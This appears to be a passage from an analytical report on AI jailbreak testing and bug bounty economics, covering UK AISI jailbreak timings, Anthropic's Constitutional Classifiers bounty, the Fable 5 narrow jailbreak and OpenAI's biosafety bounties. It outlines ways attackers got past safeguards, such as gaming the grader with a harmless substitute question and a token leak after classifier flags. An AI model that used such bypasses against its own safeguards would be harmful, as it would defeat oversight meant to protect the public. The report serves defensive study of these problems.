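More capable targets aren't reliably safer, either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found almost no relationship between capability and robustness (R² = 0.097) in data from human attackers, and it attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them. The two findings are compatible if capability improves robustness mostly among models with similar safety training. Even in Panfilov and colleagues' data, four early Llama models were far more robust than their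 capability scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety tuning.

There is less evidence on how yield grows with the compute spent training an attacker. Over six months, OpenAI used increasing amounts of compute to train a series of stronger attackers, ending with GPT-Red, but the attackers' tasks and targets probably changed as well. Panfilov and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders gained from extra adversarial training.

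More training can also raise an attacker's success rate while making its attacks less varied. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes three runs in which a 14-billion-parameter attacker trained alongside a smaller defender and earned reward only for success. After 24 updates, the attacker's success rate was still rising, but its attacks on each request were only 61% to 63% as spread out as they had been before training.

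### Time to a jailbreak since 2024

Repairing weaknesses makes a model take longer to break, even if the attacker stays the same. In the three-weakness example, a tester needs about 9 attempts on average to succeed. After the developer repairs the most common weakness, the average rises to about 91 attempts, and after the second most common is repaired, it rises to 1,000. A large increase in the time needed to break a model can therefore come from fixing one or two common weaknesses.

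UK AISI provides the best-matched comparison. Its experts looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second, a roughly 40-fold increase. AISI has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

A single search time is a noisy measurement. If two models were equally hard to break and the chance of success stayed constant throughout each search, the second would still take at least three times as long as the first in a quarter of comparisons. A 40-fold gap would arise by luck only about 2% of the time, so the difference between AISI's two models is probably real. But its size is hard to interpret, because the two searches involved different work. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, calls time "a pretty rough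 metric" and explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew but had to invent a new one for the second.

Jailbreak times also vary widely within a single period. Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours.

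Gray Swan, which launched its public red-teaming Arena in September 2024, describes a similar improvement. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says contestants broke some open Chinese models within minutes and could usually break the best-protected models within about a day. He says the labs have since made their models substantially more robust.

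In a more recent test, Davies's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The security vendor Penligent reports that, according to the GPT-5.6 system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

| Period | Attackers | Target and kind of request | Time to a jailbreak |
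|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Arena contestants | Some open Chinese models | Minutes |
| September 2024 | Arena contestants | Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Many hours, usually within about a day |
| 2024–2025 | UK AISI | A leading model, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| 2024–2025 | UK AISI | A leading model released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
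| Reported in May 2026 | UK AISI | OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, hacking | About 6 hours |
| Before GPT-5.6's launch in 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-5.6, cyberattacks | Hours, in some cases |

The requests differed between years and the attackers improved, so the times in the table don't form a single trend. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. The fall from seven hours in 2025 to six in 2026 therefore doesn't mean that defenders stopped making progress. With its 2024 methods, the team would probably have needed more than six hours in 2026.

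The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on the tester's access. When AISI tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of its models without some of their guardrails, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. OpenAI also turned off some protections so that AISI could test others separately. An outsider without this access would probably take much longer to find the same jailbreak.

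### Why yield might fall

A falling yield may mean that the target has become safer, that the attackers have run out of new attacks to try, or that fewer people are looking. Developers can tell these explanations apart by keeping an old model as a control and bringing in a new kind of attacker.

| Reason for the fall | Today's usual attackers on the old model | A new kind of attacker on the new model |
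|---|---|---|
| Safer target | Succeed about as often as before | Also struggles |
| Tired method | Still succeed, mostly with known attacks | Soon finds weaknesses |
| Smaller pool of attackers | Find less in total than the earlier, larger pool | Finds about as much as it would on the old model |

In OpenAI's test on ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 got stuck while GPT-Red kept making progress. Anyone who had run only GPT-5.5 might have concluded that the coding agent had no more weaknesses within reach, when it was the attacker that had reached its limit.

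Running one attacker against successive models comes closer to measuring the target's robustness. Wallace and colleagues did this with GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.3, and its success rate fell with each release, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. The method stayed the same, so a lack of effort can't explain the fall. But these models had trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors, so the rate could have fallen because the models became safer overall or because they learned to resist this particular method.

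Replaying a fixed set of old attacks is similarly limited, because it can't reveal an attack that nobody has written yet. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that the newer model resists known attacks better. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says that it combined tests of previously found jailbreaks with new rounds of automated red-teaming by its latest attackers. The new rounds are more informative about what remains to be found.

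A smaller pool of attackers is harder to detect, because contests often publish how many people registered but seldom how many hours they worked. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack frontier models, since setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The Arena's online community is still at its peak of about 15,000 members, but that figure alone wouldn't show a decline in effort. Fredrikson says keeping members engaged has taken a lot of work, and pay may be part of why they keep searching.

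Logging hours would help organisers tell whether a target has become harder to break, provided that they compare equal amounts of effort. Suppose contestants find 50 weaknesses in 1,000 hours one year and 30 in 200 hours the next. The total has fallen by 40% and finds per hour have tripled, but neither figure shows whether the target changed. If the first 200 hours of the earlier contest also produced 30 finds, the target was probably no harder the second time, and the total fell because people stopped sooner.

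Even this comparison is misleading if the most skilled people are the ones who leave, which is why an unchanged model is valuable as a control. Companies eventually withdraw old commercial models, so a contest that plans to run for years would benefit from including an open-weight model, which its organisers can keep unchanged.

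## What software bug bounties show about payment

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report a weakness. Software companies have offered bounties for much longer than AI companies have paid for jailbreaks, so there is more evidence on how people respond to software bounties.

### When a search is worth the effort

Economists usually assume that a hunter, someone who searches for bugs in the hope of a bounty, weighs the likely reward against the effort. Searching is worthwhile as long as

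*p* × *R* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of being the first to report a valid bug, *R* is the reward and *c* is the cost of the search, mostly in time. If a search takes $150 of effort and has a 2% chance of success, the break-even reward is $7,500. Once other people have found the easy bugs and the chance has dropped to 1%, it is $15,000. A company that keeps its reward at $10,000 will then lose this hunter, even though bugs remain.

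The chance *p* depends on rivals as well as on skill. A hunter with a 4% chance of finding a bug and a 50% chance of then reporting it first has a *p* of 2%. If a higher reward attracts more rivals and the chance of being first drops to 25%, *p* halves and the break-even reward doubles. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) assumes that hunters keep joining until the expected payoff just covers the cost of taking part. Under that assumption, a higher reward attracts more hunters but leaves the last one to join no better off.

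Bug hunters have motives besides money, since a good find can also bring a reputation or a job. According to Oyama and colleagues, Sridhar and Ng studied more than 3,800 monthly records from programmes on the HackerOne platform and found that the number of reports depended only weakly on the size of the bounty.

### How the rules steer the search

Most programmes pay only the first person to report a bug. This saves the company from paying twice and encourages people to report quickly, but a hunter can spend a week on a bug and go unpaid because somebody else reported it a day earlier. This happens more often when more people are hunting. Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, cited by Oyama and colleagues, found that an influx of hunters during the Covid-19 pandemic led to a disproportionate rise in duplicate reports of valid bugs.

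Rewards also depend on severity. Since July 2024, Google has offered up to $101,010 to someone who can run their own code on its most sensitive systems, and $200 to someone who can run code in a victim's browser through one of its least important sites. For the same effort, a hunter would earn about as much on average from pursuing the larger reward, even with one five-hundredth the chance of success.

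Scope rules make some findings ineligible for payment. The code-hosting platform GitHub lists categories of report that it will not pay for, and it treats a prompt injection as the user's responsibility if the user chose to give the malicious content to an AI tool. Bug hunters who want money have little reason to look for such attacks, however harmful they might be.

A company can instead pay for time, as Google sometimes does through grants to top researchers. With a prize, the hunter bears the risk of finding nothing. If each search has a 2% chance of success, 50 searches cost $7,500 of effort and still have a 36% chance of earning nothing. Payment for time removes this risk and makes people more willing to try unlikely ideas, but it weakens their reason to work hard or to abandon a hopeless search.

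Another proposal, from Ozment, is a reward that starts low and rises until somebody reports a bug. The reward could rise with the hunter's break-even point, from $7,500 to $15,000, as the easy bugs disappear. Hunters might delay reporting a bug while the reward rises, although the risk that a rival reports it first limits how long they can wait.

### Planting a bug

A company can also attract hunters without raising the reward for real bugs. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, propose that it plant a bug, tell hunters it exists, and pay whoever finds it.

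Suppose a company pays $5,000 for a real bug, and a hunter has a 2% chance of winning that reward by putting in $150 worth of effort. The expected reward is $100, which doesn't cover the effort. If the company also plants a bug and offers $500 for it, and the hunter has a 20% chance of winning that, the total expected reward rises to $200. The hunter now has a reason to search, and may find a real bug along the way.

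In the formal model, each hunter knows their own cost of searching and cares only about average winnings. Everyone who searches has the same chance of finding a given bug, and if several people find it, one of them is chosen at random to get the prize. The company's limited budget must cover every prize it promises.

Planting a bug is useful because the company's prize budget is limited. The company has to set aside prize money for a real bug that may not exist, but it knows a planted bug exists and can choose how easy it is to find. A dollar promised for a planted bug therefore attracts more searching than a dollar promised for a real one. One planted bug is enough, because the company does best to put all the money for planted bugs on the one that is easiest to find.

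Gersbach and colleagues give an example with two hunters, whose search costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A real bug exists with 50% probability, a searcher finds it half the time, and finding it is worth 2 to the company. With a prize budget of 0.5 and no planted bug, each hunter searches 12% of the time and the company gains 0.088 on average after paying prizes. By the paper's formulas, moving about a third of the budget to a planted bug that every searcher finds raises the search rate to 22% and the company's average gain to 0.111. With a budget above about 0.94, a planted bug would add nothing.

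In the model, anyone who searches looks for every bug at once. A real hunter might look only for the easy planted bug, collect the money and leave. In the example, the company could get the same amount of searching by spending half its budget on the planted bug and offering nothing for the real one, but then nobody would have a financial reason to report the real one.

Hunters also need to trust that the planted bug exists. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the company publish a cryptographic commitment to the altered code at the start and open it at the end. A zero-knowledge proof could show from the start that a bug exists without revealing where it is.

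Planted bugs may be more useful for testing the hunters. A company with too many reports could start with those from people who found the planted bug. The number who find it would also give some idea of how many people are searching seriously, which contest organisers rarely know.

### One hunter's falling returns

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied the rewards that 35 public HackerOne programmes had paid by February 2016. Within a single programme, the frequency with which hunters reached their *k*th bug fell roughly as *k*^(−1.85), while their total reward by that point rose as *k*^1.40. The paper measures expected payoff as the product of the two, *k*^(−0.45), which falls to about 35% of its starting value by the tenth bug. Across all programmes together, the same measure rises slowly, as *k*^0.19. Hunters therefore seem to do better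 by moving between programmes than by staying with one.

Maillart and colleagues attribute this to differences in skill and ways of thinking. Each person notices certain kinds of bug and, after reporting those, has much more trouble finding others, while a newcomer notices different ones. Doubling the number of hunters in a programme went with about 2.1 times as many bugs found. The researchers recommend that companies focus on recruiting new people rather than keeping those who have already done well.

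New programmes also draw hunters away from old ones. Each additional programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then fell as 1/*t*^0.4, so the rate after 50 weeks would be about 40% of the rate after five. The number of reports to a programme can therefore fall because hunters have found easier bugs elsewhere.

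These patterns are weaker evidence about their causes. A hunter who stops after five bugs because a better programme has opened looks the same in the data as one who can't find a sixth. Maillart and colleagues had no record of how long people searched, which would have helped distinguish these cases. The case for newcomers is plausible but rests on correlations. Programmes with many easy bugs probably also attract more hunters, so the link between the number of hunters and the number of discoveries doesn't show what recruiting more people would achieve.

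### What happened when Google raised its rewards

Comparing programmes that pay different amounts has a similar problem, because the programmes also differ in their software and reputation. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) instead studies one programme before and after a large increase in rewards. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010, but barely changed rewards for the least important systems. The data cover more than 900 distinct vulnerabilities from the 18 months before the increase and the six months starting in July. Two other Google programmes, whose posted rewards stayed about the same, served as a comparison.

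The table shows the change in bugs found and in the average reward Google paid. Elasticity is the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in reward, so an elasticity of 0.2 means doubling the reward is associated with 20% more bugs. Tier 0 covers the systems with the widest impact, and "high merit" marks reports that reviewers considered exceptional. The first four Tier 0 figures can be derived from other numbers in the paper.

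| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Change in bugs | Change in average reward | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% | +177% | 0.21 (0.09–0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +55% | +230% | 0.24 (0.08–0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | +211% | +157% | 1.34 (0.36–5.39) |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about +900% | about +124% | 7.24 (2.20–32.44) |

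The total number of bugs reported rose much less than the rewards did. Google's monthly payments nearly quadrupled, from about $53,000 to $202,000, so each additional bug cost roughly $11,500. Much of the extra money went to people who would probably have reported something anyway. But Google mainly wanted more of the most valuable bugs, and reports of those increased sharply.

The Tier 0 elasticity looks very large because there were so few of these bugs before the reward increase. The figures imply about six in the preceding 18 months and 20 in the six months after. That is a sharp rise, but the interval around the elasticity is so wide that it gives little guidance on how many more bugs another increase would bring in.

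Wang and colleagues also tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, which is harder to explain by a gradual trend. The monthly count of Tier 0 bugs jumped by about 2.3, a statistically significant increase. The estimated jump for all bugs was 10 a month, but the data were consistent with anything from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28.

Other changes could have contributed to the increase. In October 2024, Google moved its cloud products, the source of about 40% of earlier bugs, into a separate programme, and the publicity may have attracted hunters. Without the cloud bugs, the overall increase disappears, but the increase in high-value bugs remains. New software may also have contained more bugs. In July 2024, Google changed the categories in its reward table as well as the amounts, so some of the rise in Tier 0 bugs could be relabelling if reviewers began to classify bugs differently.

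Both veterans and newcomers contributed to the gain. People who had taken part before the increase found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs after it, probably because harder searches had become worth their time. The number of new participants each month hardly changed, but a small group of newcomers were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals respond to higher rewards, while people who find a bug by accident need only enough money to make reporting it worthwhile.

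It is unclear where the productive newcomers came from. Few had moved from Google's other programmes, but some may have come from other companies, whose rewards had not risen. If so, part of Google's gain came at those companies' expense, and raising bounties across the industry would achieve less than this study suggests.

### When a report costs almost nothing

The Google data end in 2024, before AI tools made it easy to write a convincing report about a bug that doesn't exist. Suppose such a report costs $1 to produce and has a one in 5,000 chance of earning $10,000. The expected reward is $2, so sending it is profitable. If the company spends $50 of staff time checking each report, it will spend $250,000 per real bug found this way. A higher bounty would make the problem worse by raising the expected reward for sending these reports.

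Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, told LWN that about one in six security reports used to describe a real flaw, but AI-generated reports had reduced this to one in 20 or 30. He suspected that curl's bounties, which ranged from $500 to $10,000, attracted these reports. The large bounty platforms had the same trouble. Oyama and colleagues note that Bugcrowd reported its queue had grown 334% over three weeks.

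*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes how the bottleneck has moved from spotting obviously bad reports to working out whether a well-written one identifies a real vulnerability. Reviewers can no longer rely on good writing as a sign of careful work.

GitHub changed its bounty twice in 2026 to deal with this. In May it began requiring a working demonstration of the attack and started offering branded merchandise instead of cash for findings with little security impact. From 27 July it split the programme in two and replaced its wide payment ranges with fixed amounts (GitHub, 2026).

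| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Hunters qualify for the private programme with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. If a search takes $150 of effort and has a 2% chance of finding a high-severity bug, the expected reward is $100 in the public programme and $400 in the private one. The search is therefore worthwhile for a member, but a loss for a newcomer unless they also value the chance to qualify for higher rewards later.

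Newcomers to the public programme can send at most four reports until they have built up a record of valid ones. This limit discourages careless reports without charging a fee, because each one uses up one of the four. Someone hoping to profit from 5,000 worthless reports would need many accounts.

Other platforms use different restrictions. Immunefi allows new hunters one report a day until they earn their first payment. Cantina takes a deposit, which it keeps if the report is spam and returns if the hunter made an honest mistake. Even a $5 deposit would turn the $2 gamble above into an average loss of about $4.

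Such rules can also put off good hunters. In Oyama and colleagues' model, hunters and criminals race to find the same severe bugs, but only the hunters face the platform's rules. In their main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert hunters from about 26 to 9. If checking reports is free, the company's total cost rises from 13.1 to 14.3 units because criminals find more bugs first. If checking is moderately expensive, the savings from having fewer reports to check almost cancel this loss, and if it is more expensive, the company gains from the stricter rules. A company that can readjust its bounty never gains from them in their calculations, because it can reduce the number of reports by paying less.

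The model probably understates the benefit of a well-designed rule, because it includes only expert hunters. In practice, many other people send worthless reports, and a good rule could deter them without deterring the experts. But rules can also exclude good reports. When the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, reviewers closed some of the reports without payment because they wanted proof that would have required an actual attack.

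GitHub gives the best pay and the fastest replies to people who have already succeeded, which also conflicts with Maillart and colleagues' advice to favour newcomers. This is reasonable if reviewers' time is the main constraint, since a proven hunter's report is more likely to be worth reading. But fewer people with unfamiliar skills may get started as a result, and GitHub announced the changes before it could measure that effect.

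Ending payment doesn't remove the work of checking reports. Curl closed its bounty at the start of February 2026. By April, according to Stenberg's blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the worthless reports had stopped and 15–16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the flood of worthless reports. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them written with AI, and he expected maintainers to become more overloaded. Ending the bounty may have driven away the worst senders, but better AI tools probably matter too, since maintainers of more than 20 other projects told him they had seen the same trend.

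Companies are now more selective about which vulnerability reports they pay for. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme, one of the two comparison programmes in Wang and colleagues' study. Google said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Less than two weeks after the freeze, Google quadrupled its base rewards for memory-safety bugs in Chrome, according to *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026).

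Some of the money may also move from finding bugs to fixing them. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards work on open-source software, had spent 80% of its payouts on discoveries and 20% on repairs. CSO Online (2026) reports that HackerOne, which runs the programme, paused submissions because AI has made bugs easier to find and the split between discoveries and repairs needs to change. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) predicts that programmes will pay more for reports that include a reliable demonstration, a suggested fix and a test, because these save the recipient work.

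### How jailbreaks differ from software bugs

A software company can usually tell when two reports describe the same bug, because one change to the code fixes both. A jailbreak has no faulty line of code, so the developer can only retrain the model or add a filter, which may stop one version of an attack and miss another. It can even backfire, as when AUTO-RT's success rate against R2D2 rose after a repair.

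Paying only the first finder is much harder for jailbreaks than for software bugs, because the same role-play can appear in thousands of wordings. If a programme pays for each wording, hunters will earn more by rewording an old attack than by looking for a new one, much as Anthropic's crowdworkers reused templates. If it counts every role-play as a single flaw, someone who invents a very different role-play gets nothing. Hunters who can't predict how the reviewers will decide also can't estimate *p*, and may not bother to search.

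GitHub's demand for a working demonstration is harder to apply to jailbreaks because model outputs are random. A typical software bug behaves the same way every time, but a jailbreak may work on only 2% of attempts. A reviewer who tried such a jailbreak ten times would have an 82% chance of seeing only refusals. A hunter could also send the same forbidden request hundreds of times, get one lucky answer and submit the wording as a jailbreak. A jailbreak bounty programme therefore has to state how many times it will test a submitted prompt and how many of those attempts must succeed.

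Jailbreaks are also harder to price by severity than software bugs. Google can base a bug's reward on which system the hunter broke into and what they could do there. A jailbreak's severity depends on how much the answer would help someone cause harm, which takes expertise to judge and is open to reasonable disagreement. In Anthropic's crowdworker study, reviewers often disagreed even about whether an attack had succeeded. Some bounties avoid these disputes by excluding jailbreaks, as Google's AI programme did, according to OffSeq's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

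The evidence on veterans and newcomers may not apply to jailbreaks either. Fixing a software bug removes it, so the hunters who know a product best gradually run out of bugs to find. A jailbreak technique can still work after a fix if it is reworded, and it can also work on another company's model. One contestant's simulation attack worked on nine models in the 2025 injection contest. Experience may therefore be more useful for attacking models than for finding software bugs, and a programme that followed Maillart and colleagues' advice too closely could lose the people most likely to break its next model.

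## Bounties and prizes for AI jailbreaks

People proposed paying outsiders to find harmful behaviour in AI systems several years before the first large jailbreak bounty. In 2018, the legal scholar Amit Elazari Bar On argued in the magazine Motherboard that companies should offer bounties for biased algorithms. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers try bounties for safety problems as well as bias. Twitter ran a contest in 2021 with a top prize of $3,500 for finding bias in the program that cropped users' photos. OpenAI opened a bug bounty in April 2023 that paid for security flaws but excluded jailbreaks. Later that year, Patrick Levermore of the think tank Rethink Priorities concluded that safety bounties were worth trying.

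In 2024, Anthropic started an invitation-only programme that paid for jailbreaks, seeking universal ones in high-risk areas such as weapons and cybersecurity. It reasoned that someone without scientific training would need correct answers to many questions to make a weapon, and could not tell good answers from bad ones. A jailbreak that works reliably across a whole subject would help that person far more than a single answer obtained by luck.

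### Ten forbidden questions

The programme tested Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of models that screen what users type and what the target model writes. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how outsiders tried to get past them.

About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, selecting them mostly by having a language model grade their applications for effort, skill and ethics. An estimated 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

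Sharma and colleagues estimated how many hours participants worked from usage logs, because nobody kept timesheets. They divided the programme into short blocks of time and counted every block in which a participant sent a query. They chose the block length that gave totals closest to the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It may be too high, because people can overstate how long they worked.

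Participants received a description of the defence and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer by checking how many key topics it shared with answers from a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the unguarded model's answers. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. The reward rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000.

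None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six, even with all their reports combined. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 for each estimated hour of work.

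One reported jailbreak had seemed to get answers to every question. It worked because the system sent up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) after the classifier had flagged the text as harmful. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the deployment software, not the classifiers. Finding it was still useful, since a criminal could have exploited it too.

The best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grader. Some participants replaced a dangerous question with a related harmless one, and others asked for very long answers that were likely to mention the right topics by chance. One participant asked about ordinary bean protein instead of the forbidden plant toxin. The answer scored 8 out of 12, above the pass mark of 5 and close to the 9.2 average for answers to the real question given without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues read such answers and judged them much less useful to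 a criminal than their scores implied.

A replay of the participants' prompts supports the same conclusion. Sharma and colleagues sent a random sample to a model with no safety training, and only about 16% got a passing answer. They think the participants had changed the questions so much that even a fully compliant model no longer answered the original ones. With both classifiers in place, 0.5% got a passing answer.

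The result has two other limits. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it easier to defend than a system people would want to use. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the pass mark gave participants no financial reason to improve an answer once it was half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to spend a week attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. Participants had to pass eight questions about chemical weapons in order. By then Anthropic had a version of the classifiers that raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, so the public may have faced a more permissive system than earlier participants did.

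Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that accompanied the paper, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. A chart in the post gives 339 as the number who passed the first question, so more people may have tried and failed. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their four methods universal and another borderline. The borderline one needed substantial changes for some questions and had to include parts of the last answer in the prompt.

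Anthropic offered no money at first. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quotes a critic who complained that the company was getting the community to do its work for free. On the third day, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to pass every question and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different entrants won the two prizes, and Anthropic also chose to pay the other two entrants, for a total of $55,000.

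All four successes came after the prize was announced, but this is weak evidence that the money led to them, because participants had also had several more days to learn how the classifiers behaved. The attempts in the first two days are better evidence that some people will do this work without pay.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but says that in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness they found.

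### What an unclaimed prize shows

If a prize goes unclaimed, the target may be secure, or few people may have tried for it. The number of hours people spent searching helps to separate these explanations. The 3/*n* limit for failed attempts also applies to hours. If searchers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate and spend *T* hours without finding one, that rate is at most about 3/*T* per hour.

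| Hours with no universal jailbreak | Highest rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 (invented) | One every 3.3 hours |
| 1,000 | One every 330 hours |
| 4,720 | One every 1,570 hours |

The first row could describe a well-advertised prize that five people tried for during one afternoon. Without knowing how many hours people spent trying, a reader can't tell it from the last row.

Participants in Anthropic's first programme found no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours, but this does not show that the prototype was harder to break than the system in the public demonstration. At the demonstration's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, they would still have had a 28% chance of finding none.

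The value of an hour of testing also depends on who does it and how long they have been trying. UK AISI's experts broke one leading model in just over seven hours, though with more help from the developer than a bounty hunter gets. Active participants averaged about 26 hours each in Anthropic's programme and about 11 in the demonstration. Someone who would have succeeded in the fortieth hour may have stopped in the tenth, especially if the likely reward was low. At one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a $50,000 prize is worth about $13.50 an hour to an average participant. It is worth far more to the few people who can expect to succeed within days, so an unclaimed prize is informative mainly if those people took part.

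### Narrow jailbreaks still matter

Suppose a bounty has ten questions and pays only for a single method that answers all of them. One hunter finds a method that answers nine. Another finds ten separate methods that each answer one question. Neither earns the prize, although the second has obtained every answer. A third hunter, who finds a method for one question early on, has little reason to report it and good reason to keep it as a starting point.

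Whether this matters depends on how many steps the harm takes. Sharma and colleagues give a simple model in which an attacker has to complete many steps, with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If all ten steps needed detailed answers, and the chances were independent, the attacker would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. For a harm that takes one step, the chance is 60%, and a narrow jailbreak is enough.

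In June 2026, a narrow jailbreak led to the withdrawal of two Anthropic models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it reported that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model after learning that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

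In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they did not already have. But the bounty's result could not have settled the matter, because the bounty was designed to find something else.

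Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 other narrow jailbreaks, already known to the security vendor 0DIN, worked on Fable 5 on its first day. 0DIN had counted 130 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. The fall suggests progress against known attacks, but the suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, and the totals depend on what 0DIN counts as a separate jailbreak.

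Anthropic has since opened a channel on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that does not limit reports to universal ones. It has also drafted a severity scale with its industry partners. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

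Breadth is only one of the four factors, and reviewers may raise the final rating of a narrow jailbreak if its output is dangerous enough by itself. The draft sets no rewards, but a bounty that paid according to this scale would give people a reason to report serious narrow findings.

### The biosafety bounties of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both now run standing bounties for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological weapons. The table shows how their terms have changed.

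| Start | Company | Target | Task | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | Ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Five biological questions | $25,000 |
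| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | OpenAI's set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |
| Current terms | Anthropic | Its most advanced model and live classifiers | A set of biological questions | $35,000 |

OpenAI defines success more strictly. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would get the model to answer all ten questions, each from a fresh chat. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also required that the prompt not trigger the company's moderation. Read literally, these rules exclude attacks that build up over a long conversation, which is one of the weaknesses GPT-Red had less training to find.

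Both 2025 rounds also offered $10,000 to the first team to answer every question using several prompts, a prize that the hunter with ten separate methods could have won. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) lists no such prize, only smaller awards for partial success at the company's discretion. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that this round covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, an application for programmers. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward and made the programme permanent, but did not say whether anyone had won the earlier prizes.

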